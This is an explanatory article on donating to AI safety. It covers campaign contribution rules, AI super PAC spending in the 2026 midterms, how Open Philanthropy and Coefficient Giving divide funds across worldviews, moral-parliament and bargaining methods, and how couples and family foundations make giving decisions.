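The candidate limits applied until 3 November 2026, and the other limits run to the end of the year, according to Political Law Briefing (2025). The commission adjusts the candidate and national party limits for inflation every two years, so donors planning for 2028 should check the new figures. None of these gifts is tax-deductible. Giving to a campaign doesn't avoid capital gains tax either, according to a reader who corrected an article in Transformer, a news site about AI.

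### The case for small donors

In most causes, a large foundation can do nearly anything a household can, but it can't give to political candidates. Neither can donor-advised funds, and a billionaire such as Dustin Moskovitz can give each candidate no more than anyone else can. Brennan estimated that giving the maximum to every candidate the post recommended would cost $64,000, roughly what an American in the top 1% of earners gives away after pledging a tenth of their income.

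Brennan also thinks candidates get more from a dollar than outside groups do. They pay lower advertising rates and can follow a single plan based on their own polling. Parties expect even candidates in safe seats to raise money for colleagues, so a gift can increase a politician's influence after the election.

A household also gives up less tax relief than a rich donor by giving to political causes instead of charity. A couple with an income of $300,000 who give $10,000 to charity normally take the standard deduction, so the gift saves them at most $480 in tax. A couple with an income of $5 million who give $1 million in cash save $341,250. To make up for the lost tax savings, a 501(c)(4) would have to do about 5% more good per dollar than a charity for the first couple and 52% more for the second.

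Some effective altruists say that donors should give where they have a comparative advantage, even if they prefer another cause. One example is a retired couple who like GiveWell's charities and aren't enthusiastic about AI safety. They are both citizens and pay a low tax rate. Neither works for an AI company, so groups that monitor those companies can take their money without a conflict of interest. If people like them funded AI politics while other donors paid for malaria nets, both causes might get more than if everyone gave to their favourite.

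Nobody can guarantee the other half of the exchange, because the law doesn't allow donors to trade a political contribution for a charitable one. The couple would have to trust that someone else would pay for the nets. If nobody did, they would have given up funding nets, which they value, for a political contribution they have doubts about. The argument works best for donors who already care about both causes and only need to decide which gift each of them should make.

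Contribution limits also protect small donors less than they seem to. They restrict gifts to candidates, but a rich donor can give a party over a million dollars a year and a super PAC any amount. The $20 million that Moskovitz and Tuna announced for the 2016 elections was far more than they could have given directly to a few candidates. Small donors therefore have an advantage in funding a candidate's campaign, a much weaker one in funding a party, and none in funding a super PAC.

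### Research or advocacy?

Supporters of advocacy argue that safety research achieves little unless companies use it. A company racing its competitors has reason to reject anything that slows it down, but a law can make them all take the same precaution. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, spent $310,000. In the same year, Coefficient Giving awarded nearly $40 million to the training programme MATS.

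Large funders have legal reasons to prefer research to lobbying, and some also worry about their reputation. Coefficient can fund 501(c)(4)s but has made few such grants. In August 2024, it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress. A household doesn't have these legal or reputational concerns, so its $10,000 might matter more to a lobbying group than to a laboratory with several rich backers.

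But the comparison of lobbying budgets exaggerates the gap. MIRI and PauseAI US do advocacy as 501(c)(3) charities, so donors can deduct gifts to them. Some advocates also have rich backers now. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants stricter AI rules, according to WYSU (2026). That is about 65 times the $310,000. ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on the danger of extinction, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most households can't donate to it.

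Advocates also depend on research, because a law that requires safety tests is only as good as the tests researchers design. Lobbying is harder than research for a donor to judge, because the important meetings are private and many people claim credit when a bill passes. Before giving, a couple could ask a group which bill it worked on, what changed in the text, and which lawmakers would confirm its account.

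### Political charities and donor-advised funds

Donors whose money is already in a DAF can still support politically engaged charities, and many do. In *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) studied the tax returns that American public charities filed electronically for 2020 to 2022. They counted a charity as politically engaged if it spent more than 1% of its budget on lobbying or had an affiliate that took part in election campaigns. They also included the few that reported campaigning themselves, which is illegal for charities.

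Only 1.2% of the charities met this definition. They received 5.9% of traceable grants from DAF sponsors, compared with 3.6% of contributions from all other sources, so their share of DAF grants was nearly 1.7 times as large. National sponsors, such as Fidelity Charitable, gave them a larger share than community foundations did.

Privacy may be part of the reason. When a private foundation gives through a DAF, its tax return names the sponsor instead of the charity. Flannery and Mittendorf found that for every extra ten percentage points of a sponsor's income that came from foundations, the share of its grants going to politically engaged charities was about 0.6 percentage points higher. This fits the idea that some donors use DAFs to hide political gifts, but the researchers couldn't observe motives. People who open DAFs may also be more interested in politics than other donors.

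The study can't show what AI donors do. Its data end in 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared, and it doesn't sort grants by cause or by donor. It also defines political engagement broadly. A charity that spends 2% of its budget on lobbying counts as politically engaged, and all the money it receives for research is counted too. The study excludes gifts to candidates and independent 501(c)(4)s.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

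Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to the related non-profit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

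Estimates of AI super PAC spending on the midterms vary. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The tracker covers only what super PACs reported spending for or against candidates in federal races. Most of that money was spent before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. This higher combined total probably includes state elections and other costs.

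Leading the Future also had less money than its announcements suggested. In April it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit describes the money as committed, and Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested. The network finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank.

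The table shows some of the main races. The amount for Wiener comes from *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News), and the amount for Valerie Foushee comes from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler).

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15M from Public First for Alex Bores; over $8.1M from Leading the Future against him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
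| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8M for Republican Darline Graham from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| California 11th District | $3M from Public First to a committee supporting Wiener | Wiener won |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Over $1.6M from a Public First PAC for Foushee | Foushee won |
| Florida, governor | Over $2M from Leading the Future for Republican Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but supports state AI rules that the network's funders oppose |

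Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a House seat with Public First's help. Both networks supported Donalds in Florida, where Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### Did the money change any results?

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These results are a poor measure of which network spent its money better, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

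Molly White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Elections*, lists 20 politicians who received direct gifts from AI companies and executives for races without AI super PAC spending. Eleven won, all in seats that independent analysts had rated as solid or likely for the winner's party. Seven lost, one decided not to run, and one was still waiting for a result. Here too, a donor who only compared winners' and losers' contributions could conclude that the gifts changed the results when the givers had just picked likely winners.

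The New York primary is the clearest contest between the two networks, and the side backing Bores lost despite spending nearly twice as much. He might have lost by more without the money, so the result doesn't prove that the spending was useless. A critic of Leading the Future told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the network's failure to celebrate suggested it knew it hadn't caused the result. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so it is also unclear how much Congress would have changed if Bores had won.

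Famous races also attract a lot of other money. A $7,000 gift to Bores would have been about 0.03% of what the two networks spent on that primary. A reader commenting on Transformer compared $880,000 in direct gifts with $25 million of super PAC spending on AI-related races. To have equal influence, each dollar given directly would have needed to be about 28 times as effective. A household's gift can still be worthwhile without matching the super PACs, as long as it does more good than it would elsewhere. A little-known primary may offer a better chance of that.

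A network that spends $8 million against one legislator may also persuade others not to regulate AI. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that lawmakers would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. An exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. If Jacquez is right, changes in public opinion did more for regulation than either network's donors.

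Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political gifts, has estimated that the best ones do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The 2026 election results can't confirm this estimate, but they show that donors on both sides can give large sums and lose, and that a winning candidate may not do what the donor wanted.

### Partisanship and public records

Some donors worry that AI safety could become a Democratic cause. Many of its best-known supporters in Congress and the states are Democrats, and if donors fund only Democrats, Republicans may come to see regulation as a Democratic project. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even after a large Democratic victory, a bill will probably need some Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto it.

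Public First has tried to avoid this by supporting both parties, and announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. But most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. Republicans can still succeed with the issue, as Doug Fiefia did when he won a state Senate race in Utah while openly criticising AI super PACs. The White House had pressed Fiefia, then a Utah legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Brennan recommends that Republican donors who care about AI safety ask the AI Policy Network for suggestions.

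Outside money can hurt the candidate it is meant to help. In 2022 a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent heavily on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon. Brennan thinks the spending may have made voters see Flynn as out of touch and forced on them by a cryptocurrency billionaire. A modest gift to a campaign is less likely to backfire this way, since thousands of other people also give.

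Political donations are public, so they can also harm a donor's career. Brennan thinks anyone who might want a political appointment in the Trump administration should avoid giving to Democrats or to Republicans who oppose the president, because officials may check. Rejecting someone for an ordinary civil service job because of such donations is illegal, but Brennan cites anecdotal reports that civil servants have suffered for them. This matters in AI policy, where a person working in government might do more good than a $7,000 donation. Couples have to consider both careers, because officials can look up a spouse's donations too.

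### Candidates first, or GiveWell?

Brennan recommends that American citizens and permanent residents give directly to candidates unless doing so might hurt their careers, and that most other donors give to GiveWell's All Grants Fund. Brennan's reasons for supporting candidates are as much about general politics as about AI. Brennan believes that President Trump is weakening the checks on his power, that cuts to foreign aid will kill millions of people, that his administration would regulate advanced AI badly, and that a different Congress could act on all three problems. Brennan favors the fund for people who can't or shouldn't give to candidates because GiveWell can respond quickly to gaps left by the aid cuts.

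Readers who trust the administration will reject much of this, but donors who share Brennan's politics can also disagree with the ranking. The aid cuts make a gift to GiveWell's fund more valuable whoever gives it, which is a reason for Americans to choose the fund too. GiveWell can also estimate the cost of saving a life, whereas Brennan admits that nobody really knows the cost of changing a vote.

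Suppose a couple gives a House candidate the full $14,000. At $4,500 per life, the same money would save about 3.1 lives through GiveWell's charities. Suppose also that a change of control in the House would restore enough foreign aid to save 100,000 lives, and that there is a 1% chance that this seat decides control. To match GiveWell, the gift must raise the candidate's chance of winning by

3.1 ÷ (100,000 × 0.01) = 0.31 percentage points.

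At that rate, $1 million would have to raise the chance by 22 percentage points, which seems too much to expect in an expensive race. If a change of control would save a million lives instead, $1 million would have to raise it by only 2.2 points, which is easier to believe. Brennan estimates that American aid used to save 3.3 million lives a year, so neither assumption is absurd, but no one can say which is closer to the truth.

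The calculation leaves out any benefits to democracy or AI policy, which Brennan would include. It also assumes that a new House majority could restore the aid, although the Senate and the president would have a say. Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell's charities slightly strengthens the case for giving to candidates, because it probably lowers the value of the next dollar given to the fund.

Whether to give can also depend on timing. A donor who gives before the primary can contribute twice as much as one who waits until after it, and the campaign has time to plan how to use the money. Money that arrives in the last few weeks often has little effect. The next good opportunity is therefore likely to come well before November 2028, while donors can still influence who gets on the ballot.

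## Dividing a budget when the causes cannot be ranked

A couple can compare a House race with malaria medicine because both can be measured in lives saved, but many causes share no such measure. A dollar might help save a child, spare hens from cages, or make it slightly more likely that future generations exist. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much each is worth.

### Why one cause can take everything

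A donor who wants to maximize expected good gives each additional dollar to the cause where it adds the most. A household's $10,000 is too small to use up the best opportunities in most fields, so all of it goes to one cause. A large donor gives to the first cause until another dollar there would do no more good than in the second, and only then starts to divide the money.

Investors diversify because a bad bet can ruin them. A philanthropist whose grants all fail doesn't go bankrupt, so safety alone is a poor reason to spread the money across causes. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) sets out this argument, then explains why Open Philanthropy didn't follow it.

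He illustrated the stakes by comparing malaria nets with campaigns against hen cages. At the time, nets saved a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. For a donor who valued the two years equally, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. For one who valued people 100 times more than hens, they still did 100 times as much, and for one who thought hens didn't matter, they did none. Few people have values that would make the two grants about equally good.

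Averaging the two views doesn't settle the matter for a donor who is unsure how much chickens count, as Open Philanthropy showed in 2018. Suppose the donor thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a person and that it counts for nothing. The average is 0.5%, which makes a person worth 200 chickens, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens beats one that helps 1,000 people.

But the donor could just as well measure everything in chickens. On the first view, a person is worth 100 chickens. On the second, a person is worth a very large number, say a million. The average is now about 500,000 chickens per person, and the grant for people comes out far ahead. The donor's beliefs are almost the same in both calculations, so the result differs mostly because of the unit, and nobody has a neutral way to choose the unit.

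Some donors also distrust expected-value calculations that rest on guesses about the distant future, because they doubt that anyone can usefully make such guesses.

### The 2016 case for spreading the money

Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. They may concern morality, facts, or how to handle uncertain evidence. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* is a shorter version of Karnofsky's essay. It uses "we" to mean both the foundation and Open Philanthropy, so the donors publicly adopted the policy too.

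One of Karnofsky's arguments for dividing money among worldviews holds even if they can be compared on a common scale. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has enough money to give each of ten worldviews a full budget, and the best would do five units of good with its share while the other nine would do one unit each. Spreading the money achieves 14 units, while giving it all to the best achieves only ten. Concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

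His other main argument assumes there is no common scale. In it, people with different, fixed values have to agree on a rule before they learn which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the fortune will put some of it into everyone's most important causes. Under the same guess about returns, the rich person gives up at most half of what the money could have done for their own cause, while everyone else's causes gain enormously.

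The remaining arguments are about running an organisation. Staff who know several fields can move money quickly if the funder's views change, and they can advise donors with different values. They can also learn from causes where results come sooner than in AI safety. These benefits matter little to a household. Karnofsky didn't think the approach made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

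### How Open Philanthropy planned to set the shares

The 2016 essay didn't specify how much money each worldview should get. In the 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its money into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. Of the three main worldviews, one prioritized the long-term future, another prioritized people in the nearer term, and the third prioritized both people and animals in the nearer term. The update presented equal shares as a possible starting point, but called that approach blunt and gave several reasons to depart from it.

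The most obvious basis for dividing the budget was credence, meaning roughly the chance that the funder would accept a worldview after long reflection. The amount at stake could matter too. If a funder thinks a worldview has only a 20% chance of being right, but its best grants would then be 1,000 times as good as the alternatives, there is a case for giving it more than 20% of the money. Open Philanthropy expected to make only part of this adjustment, because "1,000 times as good" assumes a common scale for comparing grants across worldviews, and that scale may not exist.

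It also suggested imagining a negotiator for each worldview. The long-term and near-term negotiators might agree to give the long-term bucket extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing permanently within 100 years turns out to be above one level, and the near-term bucket extra if it is below another. Both could gain, because each would have more money when it was most useful to them. Open Philanthropy considered honouring deals that such negotiators would have made before anyone knew which causes were promising. It thought this would favour the long term, because the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks looked better than people would have guessed in advance. The difficulty is that the funder invents both the negotiators and the terms after seeing the evidence.

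The update also described an "outlier opportunities" principle, which favours giving up a modest and ordinary amount of good on one worldview for an exceptional amount on another. In its example, a funder has $100 million to divide between hens and people. A dollar for hens does as much good as improving five years of human life, while a dollar for ordinary health charities improves one five-hundredth of a year. A treatment for a rare disease then becomes available that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million, or two years per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant, but less than half as good as spending on hens. A strict maximiser would turn it down, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

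Staff would write down their preferred shares and discuss their differences, and the donors would then make the final decision. According to the update, more than half of all available capital was expected to go to the long-term future, and at least $50 million a year each to policy and scientific research. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations.

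That 10% didn't follow from any of the worldviews. Karnofsky said that a version of himself who knew less about AI would distrust a funder that gave almost nothing to people in obvious need. Other board members worried more about deceiving themselves, since many of their causes were so ambitious. Half of the 10% was to be a fixed share of each year's giving. GiveWell could choose when to spend the other half and decided to spend it fairly quickly, and its top charities were allocated $75 million for 2017.

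### How Coefficient sets shares in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient divides its money according to how credible or well supported it finds each one. It says it has no precise formula and accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard.

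Coefficient Giving's reasoning is much more exact within one worldview. In global health, it compares each grant with giving the same money to a person who earns $50,000 a year. GiveWell uses a different measure, so in 2025 the two organisations scored samples of each other's grants to work out a conversion. Coefficient rated GiveWell's grants 11% higher than GiveWell did, but rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient gave both sets of researchers equal weight, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Together with a correction for how much of the benefit comes through health, this raised Coefficient's rating of GiveWell's recommendations by 44%. If two groups with the same worldview can differ threefold about the same grants, a precise exchange rate between preventing malaria and preventing extinction is hard to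 trust.

Coefficient Giving chose the $175 million so that its weakest grants and GiveWell's would be about equally cost-effective. By July 2026 Coefficient expected to have much more money and had lowered its own standard to about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell was still turning down anything below six, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good. This was the main reason Coefficient gave for choosing GiveWell when it raised the allocation to $1 billion. GiveWell could also handle a large sum without much work for Coefficient's staff, and its programmes produce evidence of success or failure sooner than most.

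Coefficient's leaders disagreed about whether diversification was a further reason. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thought GiveWell's safer grants added some worldview diversification to a portfolio of riskier bets on policy and research. Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, thought the comparison of returns already accounted for this.

In July Coefficient called the increase a one-off surge. But on 30 November Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a further $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. He said the reasoning was largely the same.

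Coefficient does not say in these explanations that it now finds the global health worldview more credible than before. It expects to have more money, and under its rule for spending within global health, much of that money goes to GiveWell. The $175 million would have been a little over 10% of its giving in 2026, close to the 2018 figure for straightforward charity. The $1 billion is far above that, which is consistent with the 2018 plan because the 10% was a minimum. It is much less clear how Coefficient weighs the $1 billion for GiveWell against the $1 billion for AI safety. Berger's March letter describes equalising returns within causes and "sometimes across" them, but Coefficient still faces some choices in which giving more to one worldview leaves less for another.

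### Parliaments and bargains

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different way to handle such choices, called the moral parliament. The donor imagines a parliament where each moral view gets seats in proportion to how likely the donor thinks it is to be right, so a view given a 30% chance gets 30 of 100 seats. The delegates debate and trade votes before deciding. A small group can give way on questions it cares little about in return for support on the one it cares about most, which a simple majority vote would not allow.

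Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to choose between causes, released a free Moral Parliament Tool in 2024. Users decide how many delegates each worldview gets, adjust assumptions about a set of projects, and choose a rule for reaching a decision. The tool then divides a budget. Its companion, the Portfolio Builder, deals with a different kind of uncertainty. Users enter how cost-effective each cause is, how fast its returns fall and how much risk they accept. Users of either tool must still decide which credences and decision rule to choose. A couple dividing a budget can use the tools to find out which of their assumptions change the result.

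Bargaining theory offers a more exact rule. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are how well the deal serves each side by its own standards, and d₁ and d₂ are how well each would do without a deal. If one side halves the unit it uses to measure value, its gain doubles for every possible deal, so the same deal still comes out best. This solves the chicken problem, because the sides never need a common unit.

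### Ten million dollars and three outlooks

Suppose a couple has $10 million and is 50% confident that the global poor should come first, 30% that AI and other catastrophic risks should, and 20% that farm animals should. They could spend $4 million of it on a network that detects new diseases in poor countries. If the global poor should come first, each dollar spent on the network does as much good as 70 cents given to the best health charities. If catastrophic risks should, each dollar does as much good as 80 cents spent on the best AI safety work, because the network would also catch engineered diseases. The network does nothing for farm animals.

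| Rule | Global poor | AI and other catastrophes | Farm animals | Disease network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite takes all | $10M | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional shares | $5M | $3M | $2M | $0 |
| Bargain | $3.2M | $0.8M | $2M | $4M |

Under the first two rules, the couple never funds the network, since each outlook has a better use for its own money. In the bargain, the two outlooks that value the network share its $4 million cost. If the poverty side pays x million dollars, it gets $2.8 million worth of good, a gain of 2.8 − x. The catastrophe side pays 4 − x and gets 3.2, a gain of x − 0.8. The product of the two gains is largest when x = 1.8, where each side gains the equivalent of $1 million. Measured by each side's own standards, the poverty side then has $6 million of good instead of $5 million, and the catastrophe side has $4 million instead of $3 million.

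The result of the favourite-takes-all rule depends on how the couple describe their outlooks. If they split the first one into "save lives" and "raise incomes", held at 25% each, catastrophic risk becomes the favourite at 30% and receives the whole $10 million, even though their beliefs haven't changed. The rule also ignores how much is at stake according to the other views.

This kind of relabelling doesn't change proportional shares, but the shares also don't depend on what the money can do. If good animal charities could use only $500,000, they would still get $2 million. AI safety would get $3 million whether other donors were giving it $10 million or $10 billion.

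The bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. Here the couple would use proportional shares. If the poverty side would instead get all $10 million, it would refuse the deal, because paying for the network would leave it worse off. A side can also gain by misstating what it values. If the catastrophe side claimed that the network was worth only 70 cents on the dollar, it would pay $2 million instead of $2.2 million. A couple inventing both sides could do this without noticing. The animal side gains nothing from the bargain, because it has nothing to offer that the other sides want.

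Karnofsky's argument about diminishing returns also gives little reason to divide a budget of this size. Ten million dollars would barely change total funding for AI safety or health aid, so the last dollar given to either field would do almost as much good as the first. A couple who still want to divide the money need a different reason, such as fairness between views they can't compare.

### A fixed budget for the poor

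Some donors avoid these calculations by reserving a fixed charity budget, often a tenth of their income, for the world's poorest people. They may take AI risk very seriously, and some spend most of their working lives on it, but they don't count reducing it as charity. Preventing a catastrophe would also save them and their children, so they see it as self-interest that happens to benefit everyone else.

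One argument for this rule is that a donor who has promised a tenth of their income to the poor holds that money on behalf of other people, and a new opinion about priorities isn't a good enough reason to redirect it. Another is respect. Few poor people would probably choose to spend money meant for them on AI research, and a rich donor should be slow to overrule them. Also, not everyone tries to maximise the total good they do. A person may have separate duties to family, community and strangers, and set aside something for each. Someone with these views can still think that an organisation with an impartial mission should put existential risk first.

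Critics reply that a gift does no less for strangers when the donor also benefits. If the donor cares about strangers impartially, the rule seems to have three possible explanations. The donor may not accept the impartial case for reducing existential risk, may be giving less weight to causes that also serve the donor's own interests, or may think the field needs people's time more than their money. Only the third is a claim about what works, and Coefficient Giving's staff shortage gives it some support. The donor can also reject the demand for impartiality, as someone who believes in separate duties would.

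Self-interest gives a donor little reason to fund AI safety, because almost all the benefit goes to strangers. Suppose $1 billion cuts everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 37,000, the break-even figure for matching the best poverty charities. A gift of $10,000 would then cut it by one in 3.7 billion. For a family of four, that is about one chance in a billion of saving one of them, and a smoke alarm would protect them far better for the money. A donor who gives only to the poor out of charity, and spends only on their own safety out of self-interest, will therefore give nothing to AI safety.

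The rule is still a sensible way to keep a promise, and it is easy to follow. It resembles Open Philanthropy's 10% for straightforward charity, except that Open Philanthropy left the rest of its budget free for other causes. A household could do the same by setting a minimum for giving to the poor and deciding separately whether to give more, and to what.

### When donors overrule their advisers

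The donors can reject the result of any formula the advisers use. The 2018 update described cutting budgets gradually, perhaps over several years, so that specialist staff and the groups they supported could plan.

Open Philanthropy (2024) reported that it had revised its priorities and was expanding its work on global catastrophic risks. That June, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas. People in the affected fields said these included research on whether digital systems could have minds that matter morally, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and parts of the rationalist community. The couple behind Good Ventures were still increasing their giving overall, so the cuts weren't simply due to a shortage of money.

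Dustin Moskovitz gave his reasons in comments on the EA Forum. Many readers assumed that he was protecting his reputation. He replied that controversial grants also used up his time, energy and attention, which were limited too. He wanted his giving to reflect his own values, and didn't want to answer for grants he wouldn't have chosen. He also hoped that other donors would step in, because he thought it unhealthy for so much to depend on him.

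Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, was among the sharpest critics. He argued that the damage went beyond the cancelled grants, because organisations that still had funding would avoid any topic that might embarrass the donors, and outsiders would mistake Open Philanthropy's grants for its staff's independent judgement of what was best. Lightcone lost a major source of income and appealed to the public for donations later that year. Berger said that the decision was Good Ventures' own and that Open Philanthropy would be glad to help other donors support the areas it was leaving.

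The exits fit badly with the policy Good Ventures had adopted in 2016. According to the 2018 update, the first dollars spent on a worldview may often be its outlier opportunity, because they pay for the first staff and the very best grants. The abandoned areas were small and had few other funders, so a modest sum probably mattered a lot to them. But both documents focus mainly on the money a grant requires. If a small grant worries the donor as much as a large one, closing several small areas is a reasonable way to save effort, even though it most hurts the views with the fewest other supporters.

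Habryka's complaint is harder to answer because nobody can count the projects that organisations never proposed. A donor can limit this damage by telling advisers which subjects are off limits and publishing the list, so that applicants don't have to guess. Donors can also help by giving long notice before ending a group's main grant. A group with two years' notice, rather than six months, can approach several new funders and show them results.

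Since then Coefficient Giving has sought more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. In September 2026 it said it wanted global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself, partly to reduce groupthink. The couple's wishes still matter a great deal. Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster than its advisers recommended, and in July Coefficient said it was now deferring to that preference more than before.

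## Reaching a decision within a couple or family

A single donor torn between two outlooks can imagine a negotiation between them, but members of a couple or family have to negotiate with each other and go on living together afterward. Economists have studied how couples settle their ordinary giving, most of which goes to churches, and advisers have surveyed family foundations. Little of this research concerns causes as speculative as AI risk, but it shows whose preferences tend to win.

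### Who decides in a marriage

*Charitable Giving by Married Couples* (Andreoni, Brown and Rischall, 2003) uses two American surveys that Gallup carried out in 1992 and 1994. Interviewers asked one adult in each household who was most involved in choosing its charities. Among 2,560 married couples, 53% of respondents said the couple decided together, 28% named the wife and 19% the husband.

Who made the decision was linked to where the money went. For a churchgoing family of three with an income of about $40,000, the researchers estimated that a wife in charge would give $103 a year to health charities, a husband in charge $50, and a couple deciding together $65. Wives also spread their gifts over more kinds of charity. On most measures, joint decisions were closer to the husbands' decisions than to the wives'.

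The researchers then estimated how much weight each spouse's wishes carried when the two decided together:

joint gift = 0.68 × what he would give alone + 0.26 × what she would give alone

If either spouse would give $1,000 when deciding alone, the couple give about $940 when deciding together. Andreoni and colleagues interpret the missing 6% as an effect of bargaining, since couples forgo some gifts rather than argue about them. Using a second method, which adjusts for differences between the types of couple, they estimated a much larger gap. Couples who decide jointly would give 24% more if the husband took over and 29% more if the wife did, according to this method.

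Each of these weights has a standard error of about 0.16, so equal influence is within the margin of error, although the pattern across types of charity also suggests that husbands had more influence. Only one spouse in each couple answered the questions, and the other might have disagreed about who was in charge. Couples who choose to decide together may also differ from other couples in ways that the survey didn't record. About 70% of the typical family's giving went to religious organisations, and spouses may argue less about that giving, or about different things, than they would about AI.

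In a more recent online survey of 3,500 people, conducted in May 2020, 61.5% of couples decided jointly, according to the Women's Philanthropy Institute's *Women Give 2021 has first new data in 15 years* (2021). The woman decided alone in 15.3% of couples, the man decided alone in 12.1%, and each partner decided separately in 11.1%. The institute reports that the joint share was 73% in 2005. The NonProfit Times' *Household Collaboration On Giving Declining* gives the other shares for 2005: 6.5% for women alone, 3.9% for men alone and 16.2% for separate decisions.

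So couples have become more likely to have one partner take over the giving, and less likely to run two separate budgets. The 2020 survey copied the 2005 questions as far as possible, but it was a different survey, conducted in the first months of the pandemic. The 53% from the 1990s isn't comparable with these figures, because asking who is "most involved" encourages people to name one person.

Many couples already have a kind of personal allowance. Men said they would give an average of $901 without consulting their partner, and women $311, though a few large answers could have raised both averages. *Fundraising from couples*, a paper based on the same survey, suggests that many households treat giving much like a bill. If so, a new cause has to compete with existing regular donations, and one partner has to raise it before the couple can disagree about it.

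### What family boards report

The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024) surveyed 524 American family foundations. Almost two-thirds of respondents were not family members, so the results mostly reflect how staff and advisers see the families.

The most common generational problem was that the younger generation lacked time to take part, which affected 35% of foundations. In 24%, the younger generation had moved away from the area the foundation serves. Different interests were a problem in 21%, down from 28% in the 2020 edition. Over the same period, conflict over political, social or religious views doubled to 16%, and conflict over wealth doubled to 12%. Nearly two-thirds of foundations said that none of the listed problems affected them. Even so, only 73% agreed that the family worked well together, down from 90% in 2020. The centre changed how it chose foundations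 between the two surveys, so some of these shifts may come from the sample.

Personal grant budgets are common on these boards but getting rarer. In 2015, 86% of foundations let board members make some grants at their own discretion, but in 2025 only 68% did. Almost half of those allow gifts to any cause. The sums are usually small, and in 41% of cases they come to less than 5% of the grant budget. At a foundation that gives away $1 million a year, 5% shared among five board members is $10,000 each. That would fund a small grant to an AI safety researcher, but it wouldn't support an organisation for long.

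According to *The NCFP Guide to Demystifying Decision-Making In Family Philanthropy* (Shulman, 2026), most boards vote on some things, and many aim for consensus because they value including everyone. The guide has no figures for how many boards use each method. Shulman thinks the usual mistake is to use one method for everything, and she advises families to agree on how they will decide before they discuss what to fund.

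### Five procedures and a cause that one relative doubts

If a family decides by consensus, a member who thinks funding AI safety would waste money can block a grant that another member wants. Shulman defines consensus more loosely than unanimity, as a result that everyone can live with after being heard, even if it isn't their first choice. She warns that groups often settle for the minimum that nobody objects to, which leaves a cause that sounds strange at first with a poor chance of funding.

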